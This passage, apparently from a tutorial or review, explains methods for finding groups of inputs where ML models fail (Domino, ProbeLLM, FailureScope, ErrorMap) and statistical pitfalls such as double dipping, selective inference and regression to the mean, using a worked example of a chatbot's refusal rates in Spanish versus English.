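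Domino starts fitting from groups in which nearly all the cases share one combination of correct answer and prediction, such as a correct answer of "no bird" and a prediction of "bird". Starting instead from k-means on the embeddings produced groups that mixed errors with correct predictions. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those with the largest gap between the model's predictions and the correct answers, measured by the sum of |qₖ − pₖ| over the possible answers. If 10% of a group contain a bird and the model predicts one in 80%, the gap is 0.7 for "bird" and 0.7 for "no bird", or 1.4 in total. A group with equal numbers of false alarms and misses would score 0 on this measure, even if every prediction in it were wrong.

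In the third step, Domino chooses a description for each group. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, because otherwise the best description of a group of misclassified birds would often be "bird". It then compares the result with the embeddings of candidate descriptions and returns the closest match. For one collection of photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For X-rays, they were 159,830 doctors' reports. Domino can't produce a description that isn't on its list, so an analyst today would probably have a language model write one.

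### How often Domino finds a planted slice

To test slice discovery methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. Of these, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They created the slices in three ways. The last two columns of the table show how often Domino's description of a slice in photographs matched its real name or a synonym.

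| Kind of slice | Why the model fails on it | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | It makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in training | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | The model relies on something that usually accompanies the answer, and here it doesn't | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | Up to 30% of its training labels are wrong | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In some of the cases it missed, it may have found a real group instead, because a trained model can also fail on coherent groups that nobody planted. However, the scoring was generous, because it used only the returned group that best matched each planted slice and measured what share of that group's ten strongest members belonged to the slice.

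The clearest evidence that using errors helps comes from a comparison in which every method used the same embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model scored 0.639 on average, about twice the score of the next best method, GEORGE (2020). GEORGE divides the cases by their correct answers, reduces the embeddings with UMAP and clusters each class separately, without using the errors.

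A much simpler method beat Domino's mixture model on correlation slices, which made up 520 of the 984 photograph settings. It sorted the cases into correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, without any clustering. A model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs will mostly miss the cases without a drain, so the list of misses is already close to the slice. An analyst should therefore read a sample of the misses and a sample of the false alarms before running anything more elaborate.

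The choice of embedding also mattered. For trained models on photographs, CLIP did no better than BiT, an embedding learned from images alone, though CLIP is still needed for the descriptions. Both beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 points. This is a reason to be cautious about looking for a model's blind spots in its own representation, which may not separate a rare kind of case from the rest if the model never learned to distinguish it. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, where the model has to represent the misleading feature to rely on it.

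Later methods changed the representation or the shape of the groups. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's representation to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits an ordinary Gaussian mixture. Methods based on *influence embeddings* describe each test case by how the training examples affect the model's error on it, so each group contains cases whose errors depend on similar training data. A 2025 method based on *manifold compactness* links each case to its nearest neighbours and looks for high-error cases with many links among them, so a slice can be long or curved. The benchmark scores do not show whether a person looking at the groups will draw the right conclusion. A user study of Domino and PlaneSpot tested this directly.

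### Clustering questions together with their errors

A classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a bird can be wrong in only two ways, but a language model can get a single question wrong in many ways, for example by misreading it, making an arithmetic mistake or leaving out half the answer. An embedding of the question alone can't separate these errors.

ProbeLLM, the system Huang and colleagues built to search for failures, appends a description of the model's error to each question before embedding it. GPT-5.2 writes the description by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. HDBSCAN then clusters the embeddings.

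ProbeLLM also generates most of its questions. It starts from five standard benchmarks and alternates between proposing new topics and varying earlier questions, using web search and Python to establish the correct answers. It searches more in areas where failures have been frequent, but also returns to areas it has tried less often. Huang and colleagues ran it on 12 models, with 100 steps per benchmark. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%, but these rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search targeted failures.

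To describe a cluster, ProbeLLM shows a language model a few central failures and some from the cluster's edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs are meant to keep the description from being too broad. If the tested model fails on a database design that needs three linked tables but succeeds on a similar one with two, "fails at database design" can't be the right description.

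ProbeLLM found more clusters than the original benchmarks did, and smaller ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmarks gave 2 clusters averaging 114 failures each, and ProbeLLM gave 11 averaging 14. Models with higher error rates also had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. They may be right, but some correlation is expected anyway, because a model that fails more often gives HDBSCAN more failures to cluster. Llama 3.1 8B failed on about 80% of its questions and GPT-oss-20b on about 37%, so Llama had more than twice as many failures.

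Five people checked samples of the results and judged 94% of the reference answers correct. When they saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, they identified the odd one out 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures. These results suggest that the clusters have recognisable themes. However, the clusters depend somewhat on the HDBSCAN settings. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination did so, on average, under 55% to 82% of the combinations, depending on the model.

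Some descriptions include more than the failures show. One cluster contains database designs in which the model stored an author's name in two places, so that a change to one copy would leave the other out of date. The description of this error is accurate, but it also includes the claim that the root cause "appears to be pattern-matching against common schema templates". The failures don't show this, so an analyst should treat it as one of several possible causes.

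### Grouping tasks by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) represents each task mainly by the list of models that fail it, so a history question and a programming task are close together if the same models fail both.

Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and results from 18 models, then kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. Saban represented each task's passes and failures as a vector of 18 numbers and its text as an embedding, both scaled to length 1. The results were then multiplied by 0.9 and the text by 0.1 before the two were joined, so the results count 81 times as much as the text in squared distances. Saban reduced the joined vectors to 30 dimensions with UMAP, then clustered them with HDBSCAN and a further splitting step. This gave 25 clusters, 86.7% of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark.

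The proposed use of the clusters is to find a new model's weak areas from a small sample of tasks. To test this, Saban left out one model at a time, formed the clusters from the other 17, and used a sample of tasks to rank the clusters by how badly the missing model did on them. The measure of success was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. With 50 tasks, sampling by cluster gave a τ of 0.81, or agreement on about 90% of pairs, compared with 0.64 for sampling evenly across benchmarks and 0.34 for random sampling. The advantage disappeared with 100 tasks, where sampling by cluster scored 0.74 and sampling by benchmark 0.76. The comparison also favours sampling by cluster because the rankings are of those same clusters.

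Saban also compared the clusters with shuffled data. Each shuffle randomly rearranged every model's passes and failures across the tasks, independently of the other models. This preserved each model's overall pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail on the same tasks beyond chance. The average silhouette was 0.140 in the real data and −0.085 in the shuffled data, and none of the 1,000 shuffles matched the real value.

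This result is much weaker than it looks, because Saban kept the original cluster labels instead of clustering the shuffled data again. Those labels were fitted to the real data, so they were bound to match it better than the shuffled data. Featureless data would pass the same test. In the earlier example of a normal distribution split by k-means, shuffling the values among the cases and keeping the labels would lower the average silhouette from 0.55 to about 0. A fair comparison repeats the clustering on every shuffled dataset, as in the null model check described earlier. Saban writes that this would have taken too much computing and would not have changed the conclusion, but the claim about the conclusion can't be confirmed without running the comparison.

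Even a fair version of the test could not rule out task difficulty as the explanation. Models tend to fail the same hard tasks even if no distinct kinds of failure exist, and shuffling each model's results separately removes this overlap along with any caused by distinct kinds of failure. A stricter null model would keep each task's difficulty as well as each model's pass rate.

The clusters also depend on how the analyst fills gaps in the data. Twelve of the 18 models had results for only three of the six benchmarks, which left 55.2% of the entries missing. Saban filled each gap with the model's average pass rate and got 25 clusters. Filling them with zeros, or with the task's average, gave 10. The labels are also uncertain. In a check on an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model judged that only 54.7% of sampled tasks fitted their cluster's label.

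The grading may be a larger problem. Saban's figures imply that all four recent models failed 453 of the 500 mostly basic Python exercises in one benchmark, and 356 of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a cluster of questions about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% and the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. The results for the older models came from a public leaderboard, while Saban's own pipeline graded the recent ones. A fault in that pipeline seems a much more likely explanation than a real weakness in the recent models. If so, it affects 809 of the 1,253 tasks and may also have made the models look more alike than they are. Saban could use the most similar other model to predict which clusters a held-out model would fail, with an AUC of 0.88, but a shared grading fault would make this prediction easy.

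Saban also clustered 363 conversation tasks by the results of five models. The average silhouette was 0.92, which is unsurprising because five pass-or-fail results can form only 32 patterns, so many tasks have identical vectors. The clusters still gave some useful leads. In the largest, which contained 162 mostly long conversations, every model failed. In a cluster of 21 short conversations, GPT-5.4 failed almost everything and the other four models failed nothing, which Saban attributes to a fault in the test software. The method is useful for finding such faults, provided that somebody reads the failures before calling them weaknesses.

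### A catalogue of error types

Another option is to group failures only by what went wrong, regardless of the question's subject. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a method called ErrorMap to build a catalogue of this kind, ErrorAtlas, from the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total.

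ErrorMap uses a language model for every step, without embeddings or distances. For each failure, ErrorMap gives the language model the question, the reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. The language model lists the steps that a correct answer requires, checks each one, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. It then reads the labels in batches, groups them into categories and revises the categories as more labels arrive. Finally, it assigns every failure to a category.

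Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use two examples to illustrate answers that leave out something the question required. A Gemini model solved a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers and found all three orderings of 1, 10 and 10, but gave only one in its final answer. GPT-4o was asked what the drug Tasmar contains. It named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but didn't list the other ingredients. Grouping cases by how the model fails can reveal this similarity, whereas an embedding of the questions would put one with algebra and the other with medicines.

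ErrorAtlas has 17 categories. The most common are missing a required element (15.6% of the sampled errors), misinterpreting the specification (11.5%) and logical reasoning errors (9.1%). On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning or mathematics, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues judged that about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning, and miscalculations alone accounted for 22%. It would therefore often be wrong to infer poor reasoning from a low score on those benchmarks.

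A second language model accepted 91% of the individual analyses. It also preferred the assigned category to a random alternative 92% of the time, but this is an easy test because a random alternative is often plainly wrong. The individual labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of old and new labels by hand, the two labels described different errors in 25 pairs. The categories were more stable. A run with a larger sample and reworded instructions recovered 88% of them, while a run with a smaller model and half the original sample recovered 52%.

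The catalogue describes how models fail but has little information about which inputs they fail on. "The model makes computation errors" becomes a behavioural hypothesis only when the analyst specifies the kind of input on which to expect those errors, such as unit conversions in questions about medicine doses.

Shares of errors are also easy to misread. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors, 20 of them in computation, and a new one makes 50 errors on the same questions, 15 of them in computation. Computation errors make up 30% of the new model's errors, up from 20% for the old one, even though the new model makes fewer of them.

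### Recovering known failure patterns

All these methods can produce plausible groups. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such methods also find patterns that are known to exist. The study followed an earlier project that tried to teach people when not to rely on a language model but did not improve their accuracy on MMLU questions.

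They first needed patterns to recover. They used MMLU, whose questions are sorted by subject, and MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 mathematics problems sorted by 49 school standards. For each subject or standard they calculated two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

A group counted as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong in at least a third of its attempts. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such group, covering 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, covering 37.6%. So there were patterns worth teaching, but most of the errors fell outside them.

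Stringham and colleagues then gave four automatic methods the questions without the subjects or standards. The simplest showed GPT-4o all the failures and asked what they had in common. The second compared failures with successes, using a version of Zhong and colleagues' system for describing how two collections of text differ. The third, IntegrAI, came from the earlier teaching project. It clusters embeddings and refines each description using counterexamples from outside the cluster. The fourth builds a network of small overlapping clusters and merges neighbours when this improves the product of coverage and error ratio. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the closest description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

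| Errors of | Known patterns | Failures only | Failures against successes | IntegrAI | Network of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
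| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions themselves and found that those rated 4 were generally detailed enough to use, while those rated 3 often left out something essential. By that standard, only two results in the table are good, both on MMLU mathematics. The clustering methods had no clear advantage, since simply showing a language model the failures came first or joint first in five of the seven rows. Adding the model's written reasoning to the failures helped in some cases and hurt in others.

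The ratings probably overstate how well every method performs. They count only the best match for each known pattern, so a method isn't penalised for also producing false descriptions, which an analyst has to spend time ruling out. On the other hand, the methods may have found real patterns that don't correspond to a subject or school standard, and they got no credit for these.

Stringham and colleagues also repeated the earlier project's teaching with 20 people, using its automatically generated descriptions. Before and after the teaching, participants said whether they would use the language model for each of 20 questions. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures, but there was no control group and the questions were the same both times, so practice may explain some of the gain. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral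 scenarios, where people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit. A description of a failure pattern can therefore mislead people if it doesn't make clear which cases it covers.

### Counting the successes in a group

Coverage and error ratio also expose the main danger of grouping by errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions and gets 500 wrong.

| Subject | Questions | Errors | Error rate | Coverage | Error ratio |
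|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 16% | 0.04 |
| Tide tables | 100 | 40 | 40% | 8% | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 7,900 | 380 | 4.8% | 76% | 0.05 |

An analyst who clusters only the 500 errors may find a group of 80 about cooking and a group of 40 about tide tables. The cooking group is large only because people ask a lot about cooking, and the chatbot does slightly better on those questions than it does overall. ProbeLLM and ErrorMap both form their groups from failures alone, so neither the size of a group nor a convincing description of it shows how often the model fails on that kind of case.

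Including the successes in the clustering doesn't fully solve this. With a high γ, Domino can put the 80 cooking errors in one group and the 1,920 correct answers in another, then report a slice with a 100% error rate. The remedy is to describe the group without mentioning the error, then count every case that fits the description. "Questions about cooking" fits 2,000 cases with 80 errors, so the error rate is 4% and the apparent weakness disappears. "Questions about tide tables" fits 100 cases with 40 errors, which is worth testing.

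A high error rate within a group is also no evidence that the group is real, because a method that favours groups full of errors would return some even if the chatbot's errors were random. But random errors would be scattered across the embedding, so those groups should be looser. To check this for a classifier, the analyst can shuffle its predictions among cases with the same correct answer, rerun the whole method, and see whether the original groups are tighter than those from the shuffled predictions.

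Grouping cases by error requires enough errors. A model that is right on 99% of 2,000 questions leaves only 20 failures, and an analyst would do better to read them all. The method also requires correct answers to compare against or a reliable grader. If a language model does the grading, its mistakes can form clusters. For example, a grader that wrongly rejects answers with a decimal comma would produce a group of failures in German and Spanish. Before interpreting any group, the analyst should have a person regrade 20 of its failures.

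The refusal example has no answer key, but the analyst could use refusals instead of errors to influence the groups. That might have brought the Spanish questions about household chemicals together even if the embedding had scattered them. With or without an answer key, it makes sense to cluster the inputs as well, because a search guided by errors can miss a kind of case that has few errors in the current data but was hardly tested.

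## Testing a hypothesis that the data suggested

*Double use of data* means testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, as if the hypothesis had been fixed beforehand. Statisticians also call this double dipping or circular analysis. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) traces warnings about it back to the 1940s and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

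### A t-test on one group cut in half

Earlier, k-means split a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 into halves with means of about −0.80 and 0.80. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.60. If an analyst has 100 draws, with 50 in each half, an ordinary t-test gives

t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) = 1.60 / 0.12 ≈ 13.

A t of about 2 is significant at the 5% level, and a t of 13 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 10⁻²³, even though all 100 cases came from the same distribution. The t-test assumes that the two groups were fixed before anyone saw the values, so that only chance could make their means differ, but k-means formed the groups from the values themselves. Splitting another 100 cases from that distribution in the same way would again give a t of about 13, so this result is ordinary for data with no groups.

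In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment 2,000 times with 200 draws and Ward's method, and the t-test's p-values were far too small. Confidence intervals have the same problem. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 90% intervals for the difference between two clusters. When the data had no real signal, only 37% of the intervals contained the true difference, compared with 86% for a medium signal and 91% for a strong one.

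### Why splitting the sample does not repair the test

The standard remedy for using the same data to form and test a hypothesis is to explore one half of the data and test on the other. Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed that this doesn't work for testing whether clusters differ in the variables used to form them. The analyst has to assign each case in the second half to a cluster before comparing the clusters, and that assignment uses the same variables as the test.

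In the example, clustering the first 50 draws puts the boundary near zero. The analyst then assigns the negative values in the second half to the low cluster and the positive values to the high one. The means are again about −0.80 and 0.80, and t is about 9, lower than before only because there are half as many cases. Gao and colleagues tested the same approach with two variables, assigning each new case to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours in the first half. Across 2,000 simulated datasets with no groups, the test still rejected the null hypothesis far too often. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same failure with k-means.

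Splitting the data fails only for variables used to assign cases to clusters. It is still a sound way to test other variables, such as whether a model refused a case.

### Conditioning on the clustering

Gao and colleagues corrected the test by comparing the observed difference only with those from datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. Their p-value is the probability that such a dataset would show a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true means were equal. Statisticians call this approach *selective inference*.

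To calculate the p-value, Gao and colleagues move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their means, leaving everything else in place. They then find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one of their examples, the means are 4 units apart, and average linkage returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. Only distances in that range count in the comparison.

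The formula is simple when each case has two independent measurements with a known standard deviation σ. Let d be the observed distance between the cluster means and s the shortest distance at which the algorithm still returns these clusters. If it also returns them at every longer distance, then

p = exp[−(d² − s²) / 2c²], where c² = σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

and n₁ and n₂ are the cluster sizes. Suppose σ is 1, each cluster has 50 cases and the means are 1.60 apart.

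| Shortest distance that gives the same clusters | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ignored, as in an ordinary test (s = 0) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In the second row, the distance of 1.60 is only slightly more than the minimum needed for the algorithm to return these clusters. In the third row, the clusters are twice as far apart as they needed to be, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

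Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means by also requiring every round of the algorithm to assign the cases as it did on the original data. This extra condition makes the p-value quick to compute, but it also makes the test less likely to detect real differences. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, adapted the method to test one variable at a time. In their simulation, two real groups differed on two of ten correlated variables. After k-means, an ordinary test gave p-values that were far too small even for variables on which the groups did not differ. An analyst who describes a cluster by listing its "significant" variables is therefore likely to include some on which the real groups do not differ.

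These tests require the spread of the variables and the correlations between them, which analysts rarely know. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, show that estimating these from the data can produce false positives or hide real differences. When k-means splits one real group, the spread within the clusters underestimates the true spread, and a test that used this estimate rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level. When real groups exist, the spread of the whole dataset is too large, and a test that used it detected only 18% of real differences in one simulation, compared with 78% using the true spread.

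Their new test avoids the estimate. It randomly rearranges the cases in the two clusters while keeping their overall mean and covariance the same. It keeps only the arrangements in which the algorithm finds the same two clusters, and counts how often the clusters in these arrangements are at least as well separated as the real ones. In the same simulation, their test rejected 5.7% of true null hypotheses and detected 99% of real differences. Across their wider simulations, an ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis in 85% to 100% of runs. Their test works with any clustering algorithm that gives the same output for the same data, and takes a few seconds per pair of clusters.

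In one application, they used text embeddings reduced to 20 dimensions. They clustered 300 reviews of drugs for depression, acne and birth control into three groups, which largely matched the three conditions. The new test found a difference between every pair of groups, with p-values of 0.005 or less. They then used k-means to split 75 negative reviews of birth control into two groups. An ordinary test gave p = 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ for this split, while the new test gave p = 0.14.

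The test still assumes the cases are independent and normally distributed. It tolerated moderate departures from normality after k-means, but rejected the null hypothesis too often after average linkage when the data contained more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. It also treats the pair of clusters as given, so it doesn't account for an analyst who picks the two that look furthest apart.

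### Comparing behaviour across groups formed from inputs

Selective inference tests whether the text of the requests differs between two clusters. An analyst studying a chatbot usually wants to know whether the chatbot treats the two clusters differently, which is often easier to test. If the clustering used only the text of the requests, it could group refused requests together only through something in their text. The analyst can then compare refusal rates on the same data with an ordinary test, even if the clusters are arbitrary divisions of a continuum. The test is valid only if the analyst chooses the representation, the number of clusters and which clusters to merge before looking at refusals.

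The analyst still has to correct for the number of clusters. Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of requests regardless of content, and the analyst divides 10,000 requests into 200 clusters of 50. The average cluster will have 2 refusals, but about 10 clusters will have at least 5 by chance.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025. A cluster then needs at least 9 refusals to count as significant, and there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the 200 clusters will reach that number by chance. Alternatively, one can shuffle the refusals among all the requests 1,000 times and record the highest refusal rate in any cluster each time. If the highest rate in the real data is higher than 990 of these, p is about 0.01. When some users send many requests, the shuffling should keep each user's requests together.

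In the refusal example, the cluster of 300, with its residual of 25.1, easily passes any of these tests.

### Why the worst cluster usually looks better on new data

A correction for many clusters helps to decide whether a difference exists, but the estimate of its size is still likely to be too large. In the example with 200 identical clusters, the worst has between 6 and 7 refusals on average, a rate of about 13%. If the analyst collects 50 new requests of the same kind, the expected rate is 4%. The first rate was high partly by chance, and that chance doesn't affect the new requests. This is *regression to the mean*, also called the *winner's curse* when an estimate was chosen because it was the most extreme.

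Regression also happens when the clusters really differ. A reasonable estimate of a cluster's true rate is

estimate = m + B × (observed rate − m), where B = V / (V + S).

Here m is the average rate across clusters, V is the variance of the true rates and S is the variance due to chance within a cluster. Suppose the average refusal rate is 10% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 50 requests per cluster, chance adds a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so B is about 0.48. A cluster with an observed rate of 26% then has an expected true rate of about 18%. With 500 requests per cluster, B is 0.90 and the estimate is about 24%.

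This can mislead a team that tries to fix a model. Suppose the team retrains the model on examples from its worst cluster, and the refusal rate there falls from 26% to 18% on new requests. The retraining may have done nothing, so the team should run the old and new models on the same new requests. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error in neuroscience, where researchers group neurons by their activity before an experiment and then find that the least active ones have become more active.

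The Bonferroni correction doesn't fully solve the problem of size either. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a set of candidates in which one was truly 4 standard deviations above the rest, and calculated a 90% interval for whichever candidate came top. With the correction, the interval contained the true value in 98% of runs overall, but in only 81% of the runs where the wrong candidate came top. Without the correction, the interval never contained the true value in those runs.

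Selection matters little when one cluster has a much higher rate than the others, as in the refusal example, because the same cluster would rank first in almost any new sample. The problem is greatest for small clusters with moderately high rates, which probably make up most of the leads in a real log.

### When the errors shaped the groups

As with the cooking questions, a method that uses the model's errors to form groups can return a group full of errors even if the model does no worse on that kind of case. A significance test on the same data can't reveal this. Suppose a model errs at random on 10% of 1,000 cases, and Domino returns a group of 40 with 20 errors. The group's adjusted residual is 8.6, but new cases that fit its description would have an error rate of about 10%.

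An analyst can create the same problem by hand when they let the results shape the groups. For example, they might merge two clusters because both have many refusals, keep the number of clusters that gives the most striking gap, or narrow a description after seeing which requests the model refused. These decisions are normal in exploration, but the resulting hypothesis needs to be tested on fresh data.

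In the refusal example, the algorithm formed the cluster from inputs alone. But the analyst chose to read it because of its refusal rate, then noticed the Spanish requests and divided the cluster by language. The difference between 37.5% and 10% is too large to be luck, but it may well be smaller in a new sample because the analyst used the refusals to find it.

The simplest source of fresh data is a random part of the log that the analyst sets aside before clustering. It is best to split by user, so that one person's repeated questions don't end up on both sides. The test then has four steps:

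1. Write down the description of the group, the expected direction of the difference and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Have somebody who can't see the model's behaviour mark which of the reserved cases fit the description.
3. Compare the model's behaviour on those cases with its behaviour on the rest.
4. Report the result whichever way it comes out, and don't use the same reserved cases to test a revised description.

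Gao and colleagues' criticism of splitting does not apply here, because a person sorts the cases by a written description and the test concerns the model's behaviour. The description also lets the analyst count cases that the original group left out. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats automated slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and offers a separate tool for checking them, which tries to find every case that fits a description. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds statistical checks into slice discovery itself, testing whether a vision model's errors increase as cases match the hypothesis more strongly.

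The number of fresh cases needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, the analyst needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. For rates of 37.5% and 10%, that is about 34. For 20% and 10%, it is about 196. Because of regression to the mean, planning for the difference seen during exploration will often give a sample that is too small. Planning for half that difference is safer.

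### Testing a cause by changing one thing

Fresh data can confirm that a model refuses questions about household chemicals more often when they are in Spanish, but not that the language is the reason. Spanish speakers might ask more dangerous questions, in which case next month's log would show the same pattern. Testing a cause requires an *intervention*, which means changing that cause and keeping everything else the same.

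In the refusal example, the analyst can change the language while keeping the question the same. Suppose the analyst has people write 200 new questions about household chemicals, half in Spanish and half in English. A professional translates each into the other language, and a second translator checks that the meaning is the same. Writing half in each language matters because translations can sound stilted, and if every Spanish version were a translation, the model might be reacting to the stilted wording. The questions also need to be new because if the analyst reused those the model had refused in Spanish, regression to the mean would make the Spanish refusal rate fall on a second attempt.

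The model receives each version in a separate conversation, with the same settings. Reviewers then classify the responses as refusals or answers.

| | Refused in English | Answered in English |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in Spanish | 18 | 52 |
| Answered in Spanish | 4 | 126 |

The model refused 70 of the 200 questions in Spanish (35%) and 22 in English (11%). An ordinary comparison of these two rates would treat them as 400 unrelated questions. McNemar's test uses the pairing instead. The 18 questions refused in both languages and the 126 answered in both show nothing about which language gets more refusals, so the test uses only the other 56:

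McNemar's statistic = (52 − 4)² / (52 + 4) = 2,304 / 56 = 41.1.

If language made no difference, each of these 56 questions would be equally likely to be refused only in Spanish or only in the other language. The analyst would expect about 28 to be refused only in Spanish, but there were 52. The test statistic of 41.1 is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Some pairs will differ because the model gives varying answers to the same question, but that should happen equally often in both directions.

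The difference between the two refusal rates is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 31. In the log, the difference was 27.5 points. The two figures come from different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but there is little sign that the difference in the log came from Spanish speakers asking more dangerous things.

This confirms the analyst's hypothesis as stated, that the model refuses questions about household chemicals more often in Spanish than the same questions in English. Because both languages had the same questions, the difference in this test can't be explained by the Spanish questions being more dangerous.

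Two explanations remain: sparse safety training in Spanish and a filter that reacts to certain Spanish words. The wording of the 52 refusals should suggest which to test first. The analyst can then run another paired test, either on the same questions rewritten without *lejía* or on translated questions about medicines.

The test also doesn't show whether the Spanish refusals or the English answers are the mistake, which depends on how dangerous reviewers judge the 52 questions to be. Nor does it show that the difference is specific to household chemicals, since every question was about them. For that, the analyst would need a second set of translated questions on ordinary subjects, where they would expect a small difference based on the log.

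Some causes are harder to change in isolation. A researcher testing whether a chest drain makes a classifier more likely to detect a collapsed lung can't remove drains from patients for the purpose, and digitally erasing one from an X-ray may leave traces that affect the classifier's output. The researcher can check for this by erasing a similar area of the image where there is no drain and seeing whether the output also changes.

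### How often people's hypotheses are right

The invented analyst's hypothesis turned out to be true. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often real people's hypotheses about a real model are true. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, to detect objects in MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and did not plant any errors.

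They ran Domino and PlaneSpot separately on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and kept the top four groups for each object. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. This gave 60 groups, 20 from each source. Every photograph contained the object in question, so an error always meant the model had failed to detect it.

The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without being told which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs with the errors marked, wrote a description of one kind of photograph on which the model does badly, and selected the photographs that matched the description. They also saw 40 random photographs of the object, to give them an idea of what was normal. Three participants saw each group, and the study produced 180 hypotheses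 in total.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for photographs that matched its description. They looked through the 80 closest matches and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing which method had produced the group or how the model had done on the photographs. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the kept photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs of the object. They found fewer than 15 suitable photographs for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

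Of these hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007), but PlaneSpot's was not (p = 0.38). Domino roughly doubled the chance of a correct hypothesis, but about one in four hypotheses based on its groups was still wrong.

The participants had little way of telling which hypotheses were wrong. On average, about 13 of the 20 photographs in a Domino or PlaneSpot group fitted the participant's description, compared with 9 in a random group. But the number that fitted was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06). When at least 15 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses.

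The likely reason is that these methods select errors. A group could contain 20 photographs of giraffes near trees, most of which the model missed, even if the model detects giraffes near trees as well as any others. The description would fit every photograph, but the hypothesis that the model does worse on giraffes near trees would be false. It is therefore hard to defend the common practice of judging a method by how coherent its groups look.

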